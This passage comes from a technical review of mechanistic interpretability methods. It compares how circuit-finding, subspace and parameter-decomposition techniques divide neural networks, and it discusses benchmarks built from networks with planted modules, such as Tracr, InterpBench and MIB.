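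| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Residual | 72% | 72% |

The intended drops are 36 and 31 percentage points, and the larger unintended drop is about 3, so the index is about 0.28. That is fairly high, because guessing would give 50% accuracy, which limits the index here to about 0.37 rather than 1. But the last row shows that both tasks also rely on the residual, so the two subspaces are not the whole mechanism for either task.

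The main comparison used networks trained on 11 tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Saha and colleagues compared networks with two activation functions, which convert a unit's total input into its activation. Softplus gives only positive values, while tanh gives values between −1 and 1.

| Level | Index with softplus | Index with tanh |
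|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotations | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear maps | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, the neuron-level result came from sorting neurons by how much their activity varied during each task. A trained search for a better assignment reached only 0.08. Ablating the right subspaces did impair the two tasks selectively, so someone who examined only neurons would have wrongly concluded that the network had no separate mechanisms for them.

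The evidence from vision and language models is weaker. In these models, Saha and colleagues tried to separate an image's content from its artistic style, and a sentence's meaning from its grammar. They mostly tested the subspaces by retrieval, checking, for example, whether an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style. With linear maps, neighbours in the style subspace of the vision model Swin-Base were 16 times as likely to share the image's style as neighbours in the content subspace. The ratio was only 1.1 when the subspaces were groups of neurons.

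Retrieval shows that a subspace contains certain information, not that the model uses it. For example, in the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found a single direction that predicted motion strength well (R² = 0.77), but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They suggest a behavioural test as a next step, such as checking whether removing the content subspace impairs object recognition but not texture judgements.

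### Could the search create the separation?

A flexible enough search might find a way to damage two tasks separately even if the network had no such division. This is a concern here because Saha and colleagues periodically measured the selective drops in accuracy during training and kept the version with the largest ones, so they partly selected for the result they reported. The search for linear maps also started from the best rotation and could fall back on it, so some improvement over rotations was likely. The tanh network's 0.47 was the highest result across all the subspace sizes and limits on stretching that they tried.

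The final accuracies come from 500 held-out trials per task. This rules out a division that works only on the trials used to find it. But the held-out trials ran on the same network, so they cannot show whether the search found a division the network uses or just an effective way to disrupt the network.

The control experiments are more direct evidence against the objection. In the motion and colour networks, the learned linear maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The search also failed, as it should have, when one of the 11 tasks included all the computation of another or the two shared their core computation. In those cases, the best index in the tanh network was 0.002. In a vision model, random labels for content and style produced almost no separation.

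So flexibility alone does not produce a high index, and the division must reflect something about the network and the tasks. However, none of these controls tests whether setting a subspace to zero puts the network in states it never normally enters. Liu and Chen's results with DAS are a reason to check this, since a trained search can exploit such states even if nobody intends it.

### Would another division do as well?

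A careful intervention can show that replacing a part's activity with certain values, on certain prompts, changes a certain measure by a certain amount. It does not show that no other part would pass the same test. In the made-up network, the circuit of P, S and T and the circuit of Q, S and T are both perfectly faithful, and no faithful circuit is smaller.

With real circuits, one found on a different version of the task may even be more faithful than the one found on the prompts being tested. In the indirect object identification tests in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, the circuit found on ordinary two-person prompts had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on those prompts, while a circuit found on a different version, labelled "letter", scored 0.42 on them.

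Double dissociation doesn't prove that a partition is the true one either. In the eight-unit ring from earlier, outputs Y and Z can serve as two tasks, with each drop measured as a share of the original output. Ablating one group of the output partition removes all of Y and a quarter of Z, and ablating the other does the reverse, so the index is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. Ablating one group of the input partition removes three quarters of Z and half of Y, and ablating the other does the reverse, so the index is 0.25. Both partitions show a double dissociation, and the output partition's is stronger only because the tasks are the outputs Y and Z.

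## Do different methods find different mechanisms in the same network?

When two methods divide one network differently, they may have found two mechanisms or described one mechanism in two ways. To tell which, researchers have to compare what the parts do, not just which units or edges they contain.

### Grouping units by what drives them or by what they affect

In the eight-unit ring, units 4 and 8 both have the activation L + R, so a method that groups units by their responses to inputs would put them together. But unit 4 contributes only to output Y and unit 8 only to output Z, so a method that groups units by their effects on the output would separate them.

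Lange and colleagues tested how often this happens in trained networks. They used four measures of similarity between two units in the same layer.

| Measure | Two units are similar if | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | their activations vary together across inputs | inputs |
| Input sensitivity | small changes to the same pixels affect both | inputs |
| Output sensitivity | small changes in either one affect the same output scores | outputs |
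| Loss Hessian | the effect of one on the loss depends on the activation of the other | outputs |

Adding a normalised version of each measure made eight in total. For each of the eight, the researchers searched for the partition with the highest modularity, Q, in 249 small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Measures from the same family usually produced similar groups, but the input-based groups had little in common with the output-based ones. The researchers had expected broadly consistent results from all eight measures. The pattern held across several agreement scores.

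There were exceptions. When the networks had only weak penalties on their weights or little dropout, the input-based measures didn't agree much even with one another. With a strong penalty of one type, the two families agreed moderately.

Lange and colleagues also ran the analysis on 500 untrained networks. The output-based measures already agreed with one another in these networks, so their agreement is not evidence of anything the networks learned. The input-based measures agreed with one another only after training. The gap between the two families existed before training, and training narrowed it slightly.

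These networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that recognising digits may not have a meaningful modular solution. But the same distinction has come up in later work on other networks. In Saha and colleagues' networks, one direction predicted motion strength, but removing it hardly affected accuracy. That direction would count as important under an input-based method and unimportant under an output-based one.

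### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Circuit-finding methods all look for effects on the output, so they avoid this ambiguity. They can still return very different circuits for the same behaviour, and two studies from 2026 seem to draw conflicting conclusions from this.

In June, Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task. A prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. The task is the same whatever the words are, so the researchers could vary only how common the words were. They drew words from four bands of frequency in the Pythia models' training data, matched for word length, and added a control condition that mixed the bands in their natural proportions. They ran ACDC, a method for finding circuits, on three samples of each condition in five models, which produced 75 circuits.

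The structure of the circuits seemed to depend on word frequency. In each model, circuits for the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands, although the difference in Jaccard overlap was never more than 0.032. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. These differences alone are not enough to conclude that the models have special machinery for rare words.

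Bayat Makou and colleagues tested that idea by adding edges back:

1. Start with the edges found in all five conditions.
2. Add the edges found for only one band.
3. Measure how much accuracy rises on that band and on the others.

The "band-specific" edges improved accuracy on other bands nearly as much as on their own. In Pythia-1.4B, adding them raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1–3 points.

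The edges common to all five conditions did not preserve the full circuit's accuracy by themselves, and in Pythia-1.4B they kept only 14% of it. Including every edge found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in the four models above 70 million parameters. This figure excludes the smallest model because it was poor at the task to begin with.

Even circuits for the same band varied a lot. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. But across the models, a circuit was on average about as accurate on prompts from another sample as on prompts from its own.

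A likely reason is that many edges are close to the cut-off. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked the edges with EAP-IG, 59–84% of those found for only one band fell outside a circuit of the same size, compared with 20–32% of those found in every condition. If several edges can do the same job and none matters much alone, a small change in the prompts may affect which ones the algorithm keeps.

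But the circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for common words scored 71.7% on rarer words, while circuits for the rarer words averaged about 83% on their own frequency bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. That explanation fits the results of their second task, subject-verb agreement, where circuits for rare words were not consistently larger and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models. Edges specific to one band still gave other bands 94–99% of the benefit.

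When they also swapped activations between prompts from different bands, the output followed the swapped activations as reliably as it did within a band. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reported swaps were at the layer where they worked best, which was often the last or nearly the last. By then the activations may already contain the answer, however the model computed it.

### Could the test have found a real difference?

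A test that finds no specialisation is convincing only if it can detect specialisation when it exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt indicated which rule to use. One rule required the model to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came next. The other required it to ignore the rest of the context and answer from a table memorised during training.

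Seven of ten models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers tested whether the rules used different parts of the network. In six models, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorised rule, while ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers impaired the memorised rule but not copying. This double dissociation did not depend on the circuit-finding method.

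The full procedure then gave a clear result in all six:

| | Same rule, different samples | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average Jaccard overlap | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy when transferred | about 100% | 58% |

Guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. Edges specific to one rule also did not help on the other rule, whereas edges specific to one frequency band had helped on every band.

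So the method can detect two rules that depend on different kinds of component. It might still miss a subtler division in a large pretrained model, such as two mechanisms that use mostly the same heads but at different positions in the text. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept or removed each edge at all positions at once, so they could not rule that out.

### Keeping an edge or keeping a whole component

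The results also depend on which edges an evaluation keeps when it runs a circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the circuit's edges, while source-level evaluation also keeps every other edge that starts at the same components.

For the edges common to all conditions in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 12% at the edge level and 97% at the source level, a difference of 85 points. The difference was 22 points in the smallest model. Most of the apparent success in Pythia-1.4B came from edges the algorithm had not selected.

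Source-level evaluation can also hide disagreements. Two circuits whose edges start at the same components get the same score, even if the edges differ and one circuit doesn't work. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level scores as the main measure. That is right for claims about particular edges, but if a researcher claims only that certain heads matter, keeping all of those heads' outgoing edges is a reasonable test.

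Changing the algorithm also changed the edges. Circuits of equal size from EAP-IG and ACDC overlapped by 0.28 to 0.60 on average, depending on the model. EAP-IG showed no consistent advantage on a circuit's own band. But in the four larger models, EAP-IG's circuits reached only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy at that size, and they needed two to five times as many edges to reach half of that accuracy. The low overlap therefore does not show that the two methods found different but equally good circuits.

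### 15,840 ways to analyse one behaviour

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. In August, Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who studied the same model with the same tools would file the same documentation.

The study used GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification task. It combined different options for seven choices an analyst has to make, and took every option from published software.

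| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective for scoring edges | 7 |
| Type of ablation | 7 |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4, for the five ablations that use one |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold for choosing its size | 3 |
| Version of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which decides which prompts are sampled | 5 |

This gives 18,480 combinations, or specifications. One of the seven objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, so the other 7,561 produced a result.

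The losses differed greatly by metric. Almost every specification survived if it used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit. Only 22% survived with sufficiency, which measures how well a circuit works alone. The survival rates for the other two metrics were 32% and 37%. As a result, 52% of the surviving specifications use comprehensiveness, instead of the planned 25%. Mahale disclosed this imbalance before the main run and did not adjust for it, so the results describe the surviving specifications better than the full range of choices.

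Mahale then used a fixed program, the claim map, to turn each circuit into a short statement. The main version labels the circuit by where it mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and by its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale chose a program because a language model might have described the same circuit differently each time.

Two specifications led to different statements in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of specifications, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that a statement should be fit to file only if

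share of specifications that give the most common statement ≥ 1 − tolerance

With a tolerance of 20%, the share must be at least 80%, but even the simplest version of the claim map, which had only two possible statements, reached 73%.

Fixing any single choice still left most pairs in disagreement. If every analyst used the same metric, 59.4% of pairs would still differ. That figure mostly reflects comprehensiveness, the metric with the most survivors, which accounts for about three quarters of the pairs that share a metric. Fixing any other single choice left at least 70% of pairs in disagreement.

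### How much of the disagreement is about size?

Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and about 60% of them were at one extreme or the other. A circuit's size affects the statement directly, because size is part of the statement. Size can also affect which layers the statement includes. All the circuits of 5,000 edges or more led to the statement "early layers, distributed", while most of the sparse ones were in late layers. These statements need not contradict each other, because a small circuit could contain the last steps of a mechanism and a large one could contain those steps and everything leading up to them.

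Differences in size also explain most of the low overlap. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges, measured by Jaccard overlap, which is low whenever two circuits differ greatly in size. Based on Mahale's counts, about 47% of all pairs differed in size by a factor of at least 25, so their overlap could not exceed 4% even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one.

Among discovered circuits of the same size, 27.5% of pairs produced different statements, compared with 42.3% for random circuits, so discovered circuits are more stable than chance on average. But nearly nine in ten of the same-size pairs have either 10 edges per circuit or 10,000, so the average mostly reflects those two sizes. At sizes from 500 to 2,000 edges, the statements differed in 43–57% of discovered pairs and 0–14% of random pairs. Random circuits that large involve components throughout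 the model, so they nearly always produce the same statement.

This shows a weakness in the filing criterion. An analyst who considered only circuits of at least 5,000 edges would get the same statement every time and pass, but so would someone who chose edges at random. Single linkage looked stable for a similar reason. The criterion can rule out statements that depend on arbitrary choices, but an analyst also needs a random baseline to tell whether a statement that passes is informative about the model.

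### Almost no shared edges, equal accuracy

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used the same model and task as Mahale but deliberately searched for different circuits. Their method learns which edges to keep. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit chose the right name on every example.

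The penalty was not necessary. In 20 runs that differed only in their random starting values, the circuits averaged 99.95% accuracy, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them. So a 4% overlap does not show that two circuits differ in accuracy, even in the model Mahale studied.

Chen and colleagues go further and argue that the model normally contains many such mechanisms side by side. Their own ablations make this doubtful. Removing the first circuit left almost all of the second in place, yet the model's accuracy fell to 46%. If the second circuit were an independent route to the answer, the model should have kept working. Either the few shared edges are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is ablated. Either way, a circuit that can do the task alone is not necessarily a separate mechanism.

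Their smallest circuit, for example, has three edges, running from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output, and it was right 86.7% of the time. *Copy Suppression* studied this head, which normally lowers the scores of words already in the text. The three edges give the head no information about where to attend, so it probably spreads its attention evenly and lowers the score of the repeated name more than that of the name that occurs once. That would usually leave the right answer with the highest score, without the steps that Wang and colleagues found in the intact model.

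### Do the June and August results conflict?

Mahale presents the August results as a reply to the June study. The August circuits were right on the same examples hardly more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa = 0.015). If circuit-finding methods were sampling equivalent versions of one mechanism, the circuits should behave alike.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
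| Models | five Pythia models, 70M to 1.4B | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | copying a word from earlier in the text | indirect object identification |
| What varied | word frequency and the sample of words | seven choices of analysis |
| Circuit size | roughly 400 to 4,000 edges | 10 to 10,000 edges |
| Circuit accuracy | about 80–97% above 70M | 51–95%, rising with size |
| Main test of function | accuracy on other bands' prompts | whether circuits are right on the same examples |

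The difference in accuracy matters most, because circuits that can't do the task can't show whether the model has several ways of doing it. Bayat Makou and colleagues used circuits that mostly worked. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was close to that of guessing between two names.

The tests of function also measure different things. Suppose two circuits are each right on 95% of examples and make their mistakes independently. They will match on 90.5% of examples, but kappa will be zero, so they would pass a transfer test based on accuracy and fail one based on kappa. The June study found this pattern. In models above 70M, its circuits matched on 78–93% of examples, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and only 0.15–0.27 for circuits from different bands. The two studies therefore hardly conflict on this measure.

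Circuits from different bands oddly matched better than circuits from the same band, and the test prompts may be the reason. Circuits from the same band came from different samples, each with its own prompts. If the calculation matched results by their position in each list, and those results came from different prompts, even two identical circuits would have a kappa near zero. Mahale reused the June study's agreement measures, and about four fifths of the August pairs had different seeds and therefore different samples of prompts. The low kappa is good evidence against equivalence only if both circuits in each pair were tested on the same prompts.

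The choices that varied also differed in kind. Changing the ablation can change the question being asked, as Miller and colleagues showed, while changing the frequency of the words does not. Two of Mahale's analysts could disagree because each had correctly measured a different thing.

The objective also affects how much the circuits overlap. When Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find circuits that matched the model's whole output distribution, the least similar pair had an overlap of 0.34, compared with 0.06 when the circuits only had to produce the right name. Bayat Makou and colleagues required a match to the whole distribution, which probably made their circuits more alike.

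The task may also matter. Copying a word seems to rely on one well-known mechanism, while the model's method for identifying indirect objects includes backup heads and heads that work against the answer. Mahale plans to repeat the experiment on Pythia-160M, which is one of the June models. The studies would then share a model but still differ in task, circuit size and measurement.

A more decisive experiment would vary word frequency and the analysis choices together, on both tasks and in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. It would need three controls:

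- Compare only circuits of similar size that reach, say, 90% of the full model's accuracy in an edge-level test.
- Run every circuit on the same new prompts with the same kind of ablation.
- Record how strongly each circuit prefers the right answer on each prompt, since a count of right and wrong answers says little when mistakes are rare.

If accurate circuits of equal size still responded differently to the same prompts, Mahale's objection would hold. If their responses rose and fell together, the August disagreement would mostly come from differences in size, accuracy and prompts. Both studies could also be right about the variation they tested, if the circuits matched when only the words changed but not when the analysis changed.

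Some of this work needs no new circuits. Mahale could recalculate kappa for pairs with the same seed and prompt version, and someone could run the claim map on the 75 circuits from June to see how often their statements differ.

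## What can be learned from networks whose modules are known?

When two methods disagree about an ordinary network, nobody can check which one is right. Researchers can instead test the methods on networks whose modules they know. To make such a network, they compile a written program into weights, train a network to follow a chosen circuit, or train a tiny network on a task so simple that they can work out its mechanisms by hand. They can then compare each method's results with the known modules, although these are sometimes less certain than they seem.

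### From a program to a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs written in the language RASP into transformers. RASP operations that treat each position separately become MLP blocks, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads.

Their main example is a program that calculates, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. It has two steps:

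| Step | x | a | c | x | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x: is this token an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | second layer (MLP) |
| frac_prevs: the average of is_x up to this position | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | third layer (attention) |

Tracr first builds a graph of the program's operations and computes which values each one can produce. It then translates each operation into an MLP block or an attention head and assigns it to a layer. Finally, it gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream and outputs the weights. Here the stream has 14 dimensions: 12 hold the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. Tracr always alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, so this transformer has four layers, and the first and last do nothing.

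### Grading a method against the program

If the input and output count as nodes, the compiled transformer has six nodes and 15 possible edges. The program uses four of them:

- from the input to the MLP in the second layer, carrying the tokens
- from that MLP to the attention head in the third layer, carrying is_x
- from the input to the same head, carrying the positions that tell it where to look
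- from the head to the output, carrying the answer

A circuit-finding method gives every edge a score. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose a method patches in activations from another prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the position edge in this program then seems unnecessary, so it scores zero, like the 11 false edges. The other three true edges score higher. Pairing each of the 4 true edges with each of the 11 false edges gives 44 pairs. The method ranks the true edge higher in 33 pairs and ties in 11. Ties count as half, so the area under the ROC curve is (33 + 5.5)/44, or 0.875. If the answer key leaves out the position edge too, the same method gets an area of 1.

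### Training a network to follow a circuit

Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. Most are zero, and no two variables share a direction. Trained networks seem to use superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions, so the features must overlap. Lindner and colleagues produced some superposition by squeezing compiled transformers into fewer dimensions. But *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that components that did nothing before the squeezing still do nothing afterwards.

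Gupta and colleagues instead train a new transformer to copy the structure of a compiled one. They pair each working component of the compiled transformer with a component of the new one, which also has some spare attention heads. The training has three goals:

- When both networks have a matching component overwritten with its activation from a second input, they should give the same output.
- When a spare component has its activation overwritten in the same way, the output should stay correct.
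- When nothing is overwritten, the output should be correct.

An example adapted from theirs shows why training needs a second goal for the spare components. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 and its output is the sum of three components. Component A gives 3x + 2, B gives x and C gives −x. B and C cancel out, so the output is always right, and overwriting A has exactly the intended effect. But if x is 1 and B's output is replaced with its output for x = 2, the network's output changes from 5 to 6. B and C therefore affect the output, although the planted circuit leaves them out. Gupta and colleagues found that spare components often affected the output when they trained networks without the second goal.

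The benchmark contains 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 are based on compiled programs and one is based on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. In the plotted example, the weights are distributed similarly to those of an ordinary trained network.

These networks may still rely on spare components, meaning those outside the planted circuit. The training allows a spare component to contribute a constant amount to the output. Under mean ablation, only the planted components mattered, but under zero ablation some spare ones did too. Gupta and colleagues accept that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The training also overwrites spare components one at a time, so it could miss those that matter only in combination.

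### How circuit-finding methods score

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC (circuits) and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which learns to switch off as many components as it can without spoiling the behaviour. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time (effect size 0.74). The earlier comparison on hand-made circuits had found no clear difference between these two methods.

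Plain EAP did poorly on the planted circuits, although Syed and colleagues had found it better than ACDC at recovering hand-made ones. Training the planted networks until they passed every test left them with very small gradients. This may partly explain EAP's poor results, because both it and subnetwork probing depend on gradients. EAP-IG does too, but it averages them, which may have helped.

### Which parts of MIB have a known answer?

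The benchmark *MIB* combines a planted network with tests on ordinary language models, and only the planted network has an answer key.

| Part of MIB | What it compares a method's answer with | Is the answer known? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits in one planted network | the edges built into the network | yes |
| Circuits in four ordinary models | the full model's behaviour, using CPR and CMD | no, the scores only rank methods |
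| Causal variables in ordinary models | an algorithm that researchers think the model uses | no, the algorithm is a hypothesis |

The planted network has six layers and follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. The next table compares its results with those for the same task in two ordinary models. The methods replace activations with values from another prompt unless otherwise noted.

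| Method | Planted network, area under ROC curve (1 is best) | GPT-2 small, CMD (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every edge exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

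Exact patching has the best score of any method on GPT-2 small and the worst on the planted network. *MIB* gives two possible reasons for this. Exact patching is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples, and it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. There is only one planted network, so small differences in score mean little, and even the random scores came out at 0.44 instead of 0.5. The two results also come from different networks, so they do not prove that the faithful circuit in GPT-2 small has the wrong edges. *MIB* could have tested this more directly by also reporting CMD for the planted network.

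The test of causal variables has a different weakness, because a poor result may mean either that the method failed or, as *MIB* acknowledges, that the model has no such variable. For example, a language model adding 17 and 25 might represent "carry the one" somewhere. A method proposes a location, and the researchers replace the value there with the value from 30 + 47, which needs no carrying. If the location is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The best method succeeded on 65% of such tests in Llama-3.1 8B, and results in Gemma-2 2B were around chance.

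The intervention worked in Llama's middle layers when the pairs of sums differed only in whether there was a carry, but it failed on random pairs. The location therefore probably held the tens digit of the answer rather than the carry.

A 2025 competition based on MIB ranked entries by the area under the faithfulness curve. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well. These findings are about how well methods reproduce a model's behaviour, and they may not hold for recovering the right edges.

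### Recovering the mechanisms of toy models

Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights instead of its units or edges. It writes the weights as a sum of components, so several components can share a single weight. The components should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input.

One toy model has to squeeze five inputs through two dimensions and then reconstruct them:

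output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix W has two rows and five columns, one column for each input, and few inputs are active at the same time. If only the third input is active, setting the other columns to zero hardly changes the output. The obvious candidates for the true mechanisms are therefore five matrices that each keep one column of W. Standard matrix factorisation methods could find at most two components, because W has only two rows.

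In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) tried to recover these mechanisms with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter for each input, keeps a preset number of them and trains them to reproduce the network's output.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced this with random ablation. The method, SPD, predicts each component's importance for an input as a number g between 0 and 1, then multiplies the component by a random number between g and 1. If g is 0, the method may remove the component completely, partly or not at all, and the output should stay the same in every case.

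The table compares the columns of W with the best-matching components. Direction is their average cosine similarity, and size is the average ratio of their lengths. A perfect method would score 1 on both.

| Toy model | APD, direction | APD, size | SPD, direction | SPD, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
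| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions, extra layer | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions, extra layer | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The extra layer, which passes its values on unchanged, tests whether a method will keep splitting one mechanism into finer pieces. In the smaller model, SPD found five components for W and only two for the extra layer. Two is the fewest that can add up to that layer when each component is as simple as SPD requires.

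Both methods had problems even in these small networks. APD worked only for a narrow range of settings, and some of APD's components mixed two functions in a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. SPD's results varied with the random seed when the mechanisms were spread over several layers. SPD also finds only small pieces, which someone then has to group into mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues could group them easily because they already knew the mechanisms, so the tests did not cover grouping without that knowledge.

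For the network with 50 neurons, researchers revised what they took to be the correct decomposition. Braun and colleagues had concluded that the matrix leading out of the neurons contained 100 mechanisms, one for each function. Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure at first whether it contained 100 mechanisms or one. After running SPD, they decided that it contained one and that APD had given the wrong answer because of a poorly chosen setting. They may well be right, since SPD's components match the original computation more closely. But they used SPD's result to help decide which answer was correct, so it can't also count as a successful test of SPD on that matrix.

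In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) moved on to a real language model with 67 million parameters. Their new method, VPD, searches for the most damaging combination of ablations, because random ablations might rarely hit a harmful one. Nobody knows this model's true mechanisms, so they judged the components by how few were needed to reproduce the output, how easily people could interpret them and whether editing them changed the model as predicted. Many of the components in attention layers span several heads, so even a perfect list of heads could not have been used to check them. They add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that true mechanisms exist in non-toy networks.

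### Simulated references for software

Software engineers had earlier found a way to turn one reference decomposition into many. *Evaluating software clustering using multiple simulated authoritative decompositions* (Shtern and Tzerpos, 2011) describes LimSim, a tool meant to avoid the bias of relying on a single reference. LimSim starts with a real program's dependency graph and its reference decomposition, makes a long series of small random changes to the graph, and adjusts the reference to match each one.

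York University's *LimSim* page lists five kinds of change: merging, splitting or copying a unit, adding a dependency and removing a cycle. Each is designed to keep the adjusted reference correct for the altered graph. The tool repeats the process to produce many simulated programs, then scores each algorithm on all of them with a measure such as MoJoFM.

This makes it less likely that an algorithm will do well because of a chance feature of one graph. But all the simulated programs descend from the same original, so a questionable grouping in the original reference could affect every score. LimSim starts from a program that people wrote for a purpose, while Tracr builds a network from a decomposition that is already known. The closest equivalent to LimSim for neural networks may be the work of Liu and Chen, who planted hidden pathways in existing language models.

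### How much does success on planted modules prove?

Gupta and colleagues argue that if a method can't find the right circuit in their small, simple networks, it won't find one in a large language model. Success is weaker evidence, because each of their networks carries out only one algorithm, while a language model does many things with the same components. Bayat Makou and colleagues mention concerns that results from synthetic benchmarks may not carry over to naturally trained transformers. They still used a planted task to check that their procedure could detect two separate mechanisms.

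Failing a planted test is stronger evidence about a method than passing it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all methods work on natural networks. These methods pass a planted test 95% of the time, while the others pass it 60% of the time because the test is easy.

chance that a method works after passing = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%

chance that a method works after failing = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) = 11%

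Passing raises the chance that a method is good only from 50% to 61%, but failing lowers it to 11%. The 11% figure assumes that good methods rarely fail the test. If something odd about planted networks made good methods fail 30% of the time, a failure would lower the chance only to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40), or 43%. The tiny gradients in Gupta and colleagues' networks are this kind of oddity, so plain EAP's poor results there are weaker evidence against it than they seem. APD's failure on the toy model with the extra layer is stronger evidence against APD, because that layer is ordinary and SPD handled it.

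*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) uses planted circuits to train a method for finding circuits in unfamiliar networks. Gupta and colleagues' collection had too few distinct cases for this, so the paper adds more. It also keeps related cases together when dividing the data, which makes it harder for the method to succeed by remembering a similar program. But the method could still learn to rely on features that only planted networks have, and testing it on more planted networks would not reveal this.

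### Do sparse networks narrow the gap?

Researchers can also make trained networks easier to interpret, instead of making planted networks more realistic. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Ablating the few components in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

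*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could make sense of a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers one at a time, which was not true of ordinary models.

Nobody chose the mechanisms in these models, so they are more natural than planted ones, but the correct decomposition isn't given. Their circuits are small enough for people to check each connection, so they should be better references than the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. Like any hand-made reference, they could still contain mistakes.

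It is also unclear whether an ordinary model uses the same mechanisms as a sparse one. The 2025 study trained some sparse models together with "bridges", which convert activations between a sparse model and an existing ordinary one. The training rewards good predictions when some layers come from one model and some from the other. Good predictions would show that the two models can exchange information at the bridges, but the models could still compute that information in different ways between one bridge and the next. To find out, researchers would need to intervene on matching parts of both models.

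## Is there one right decomposition, or several for different purposes?

A planted network has a right decomposition because someone chose it. For an ordinary trained network, many incompatible decompositions might meet the usual criteria, or none might. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

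### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to give an algorithm, built from logic gates such as AND and OR, and say where in the network each gate was. They searched for explanations in two ways:

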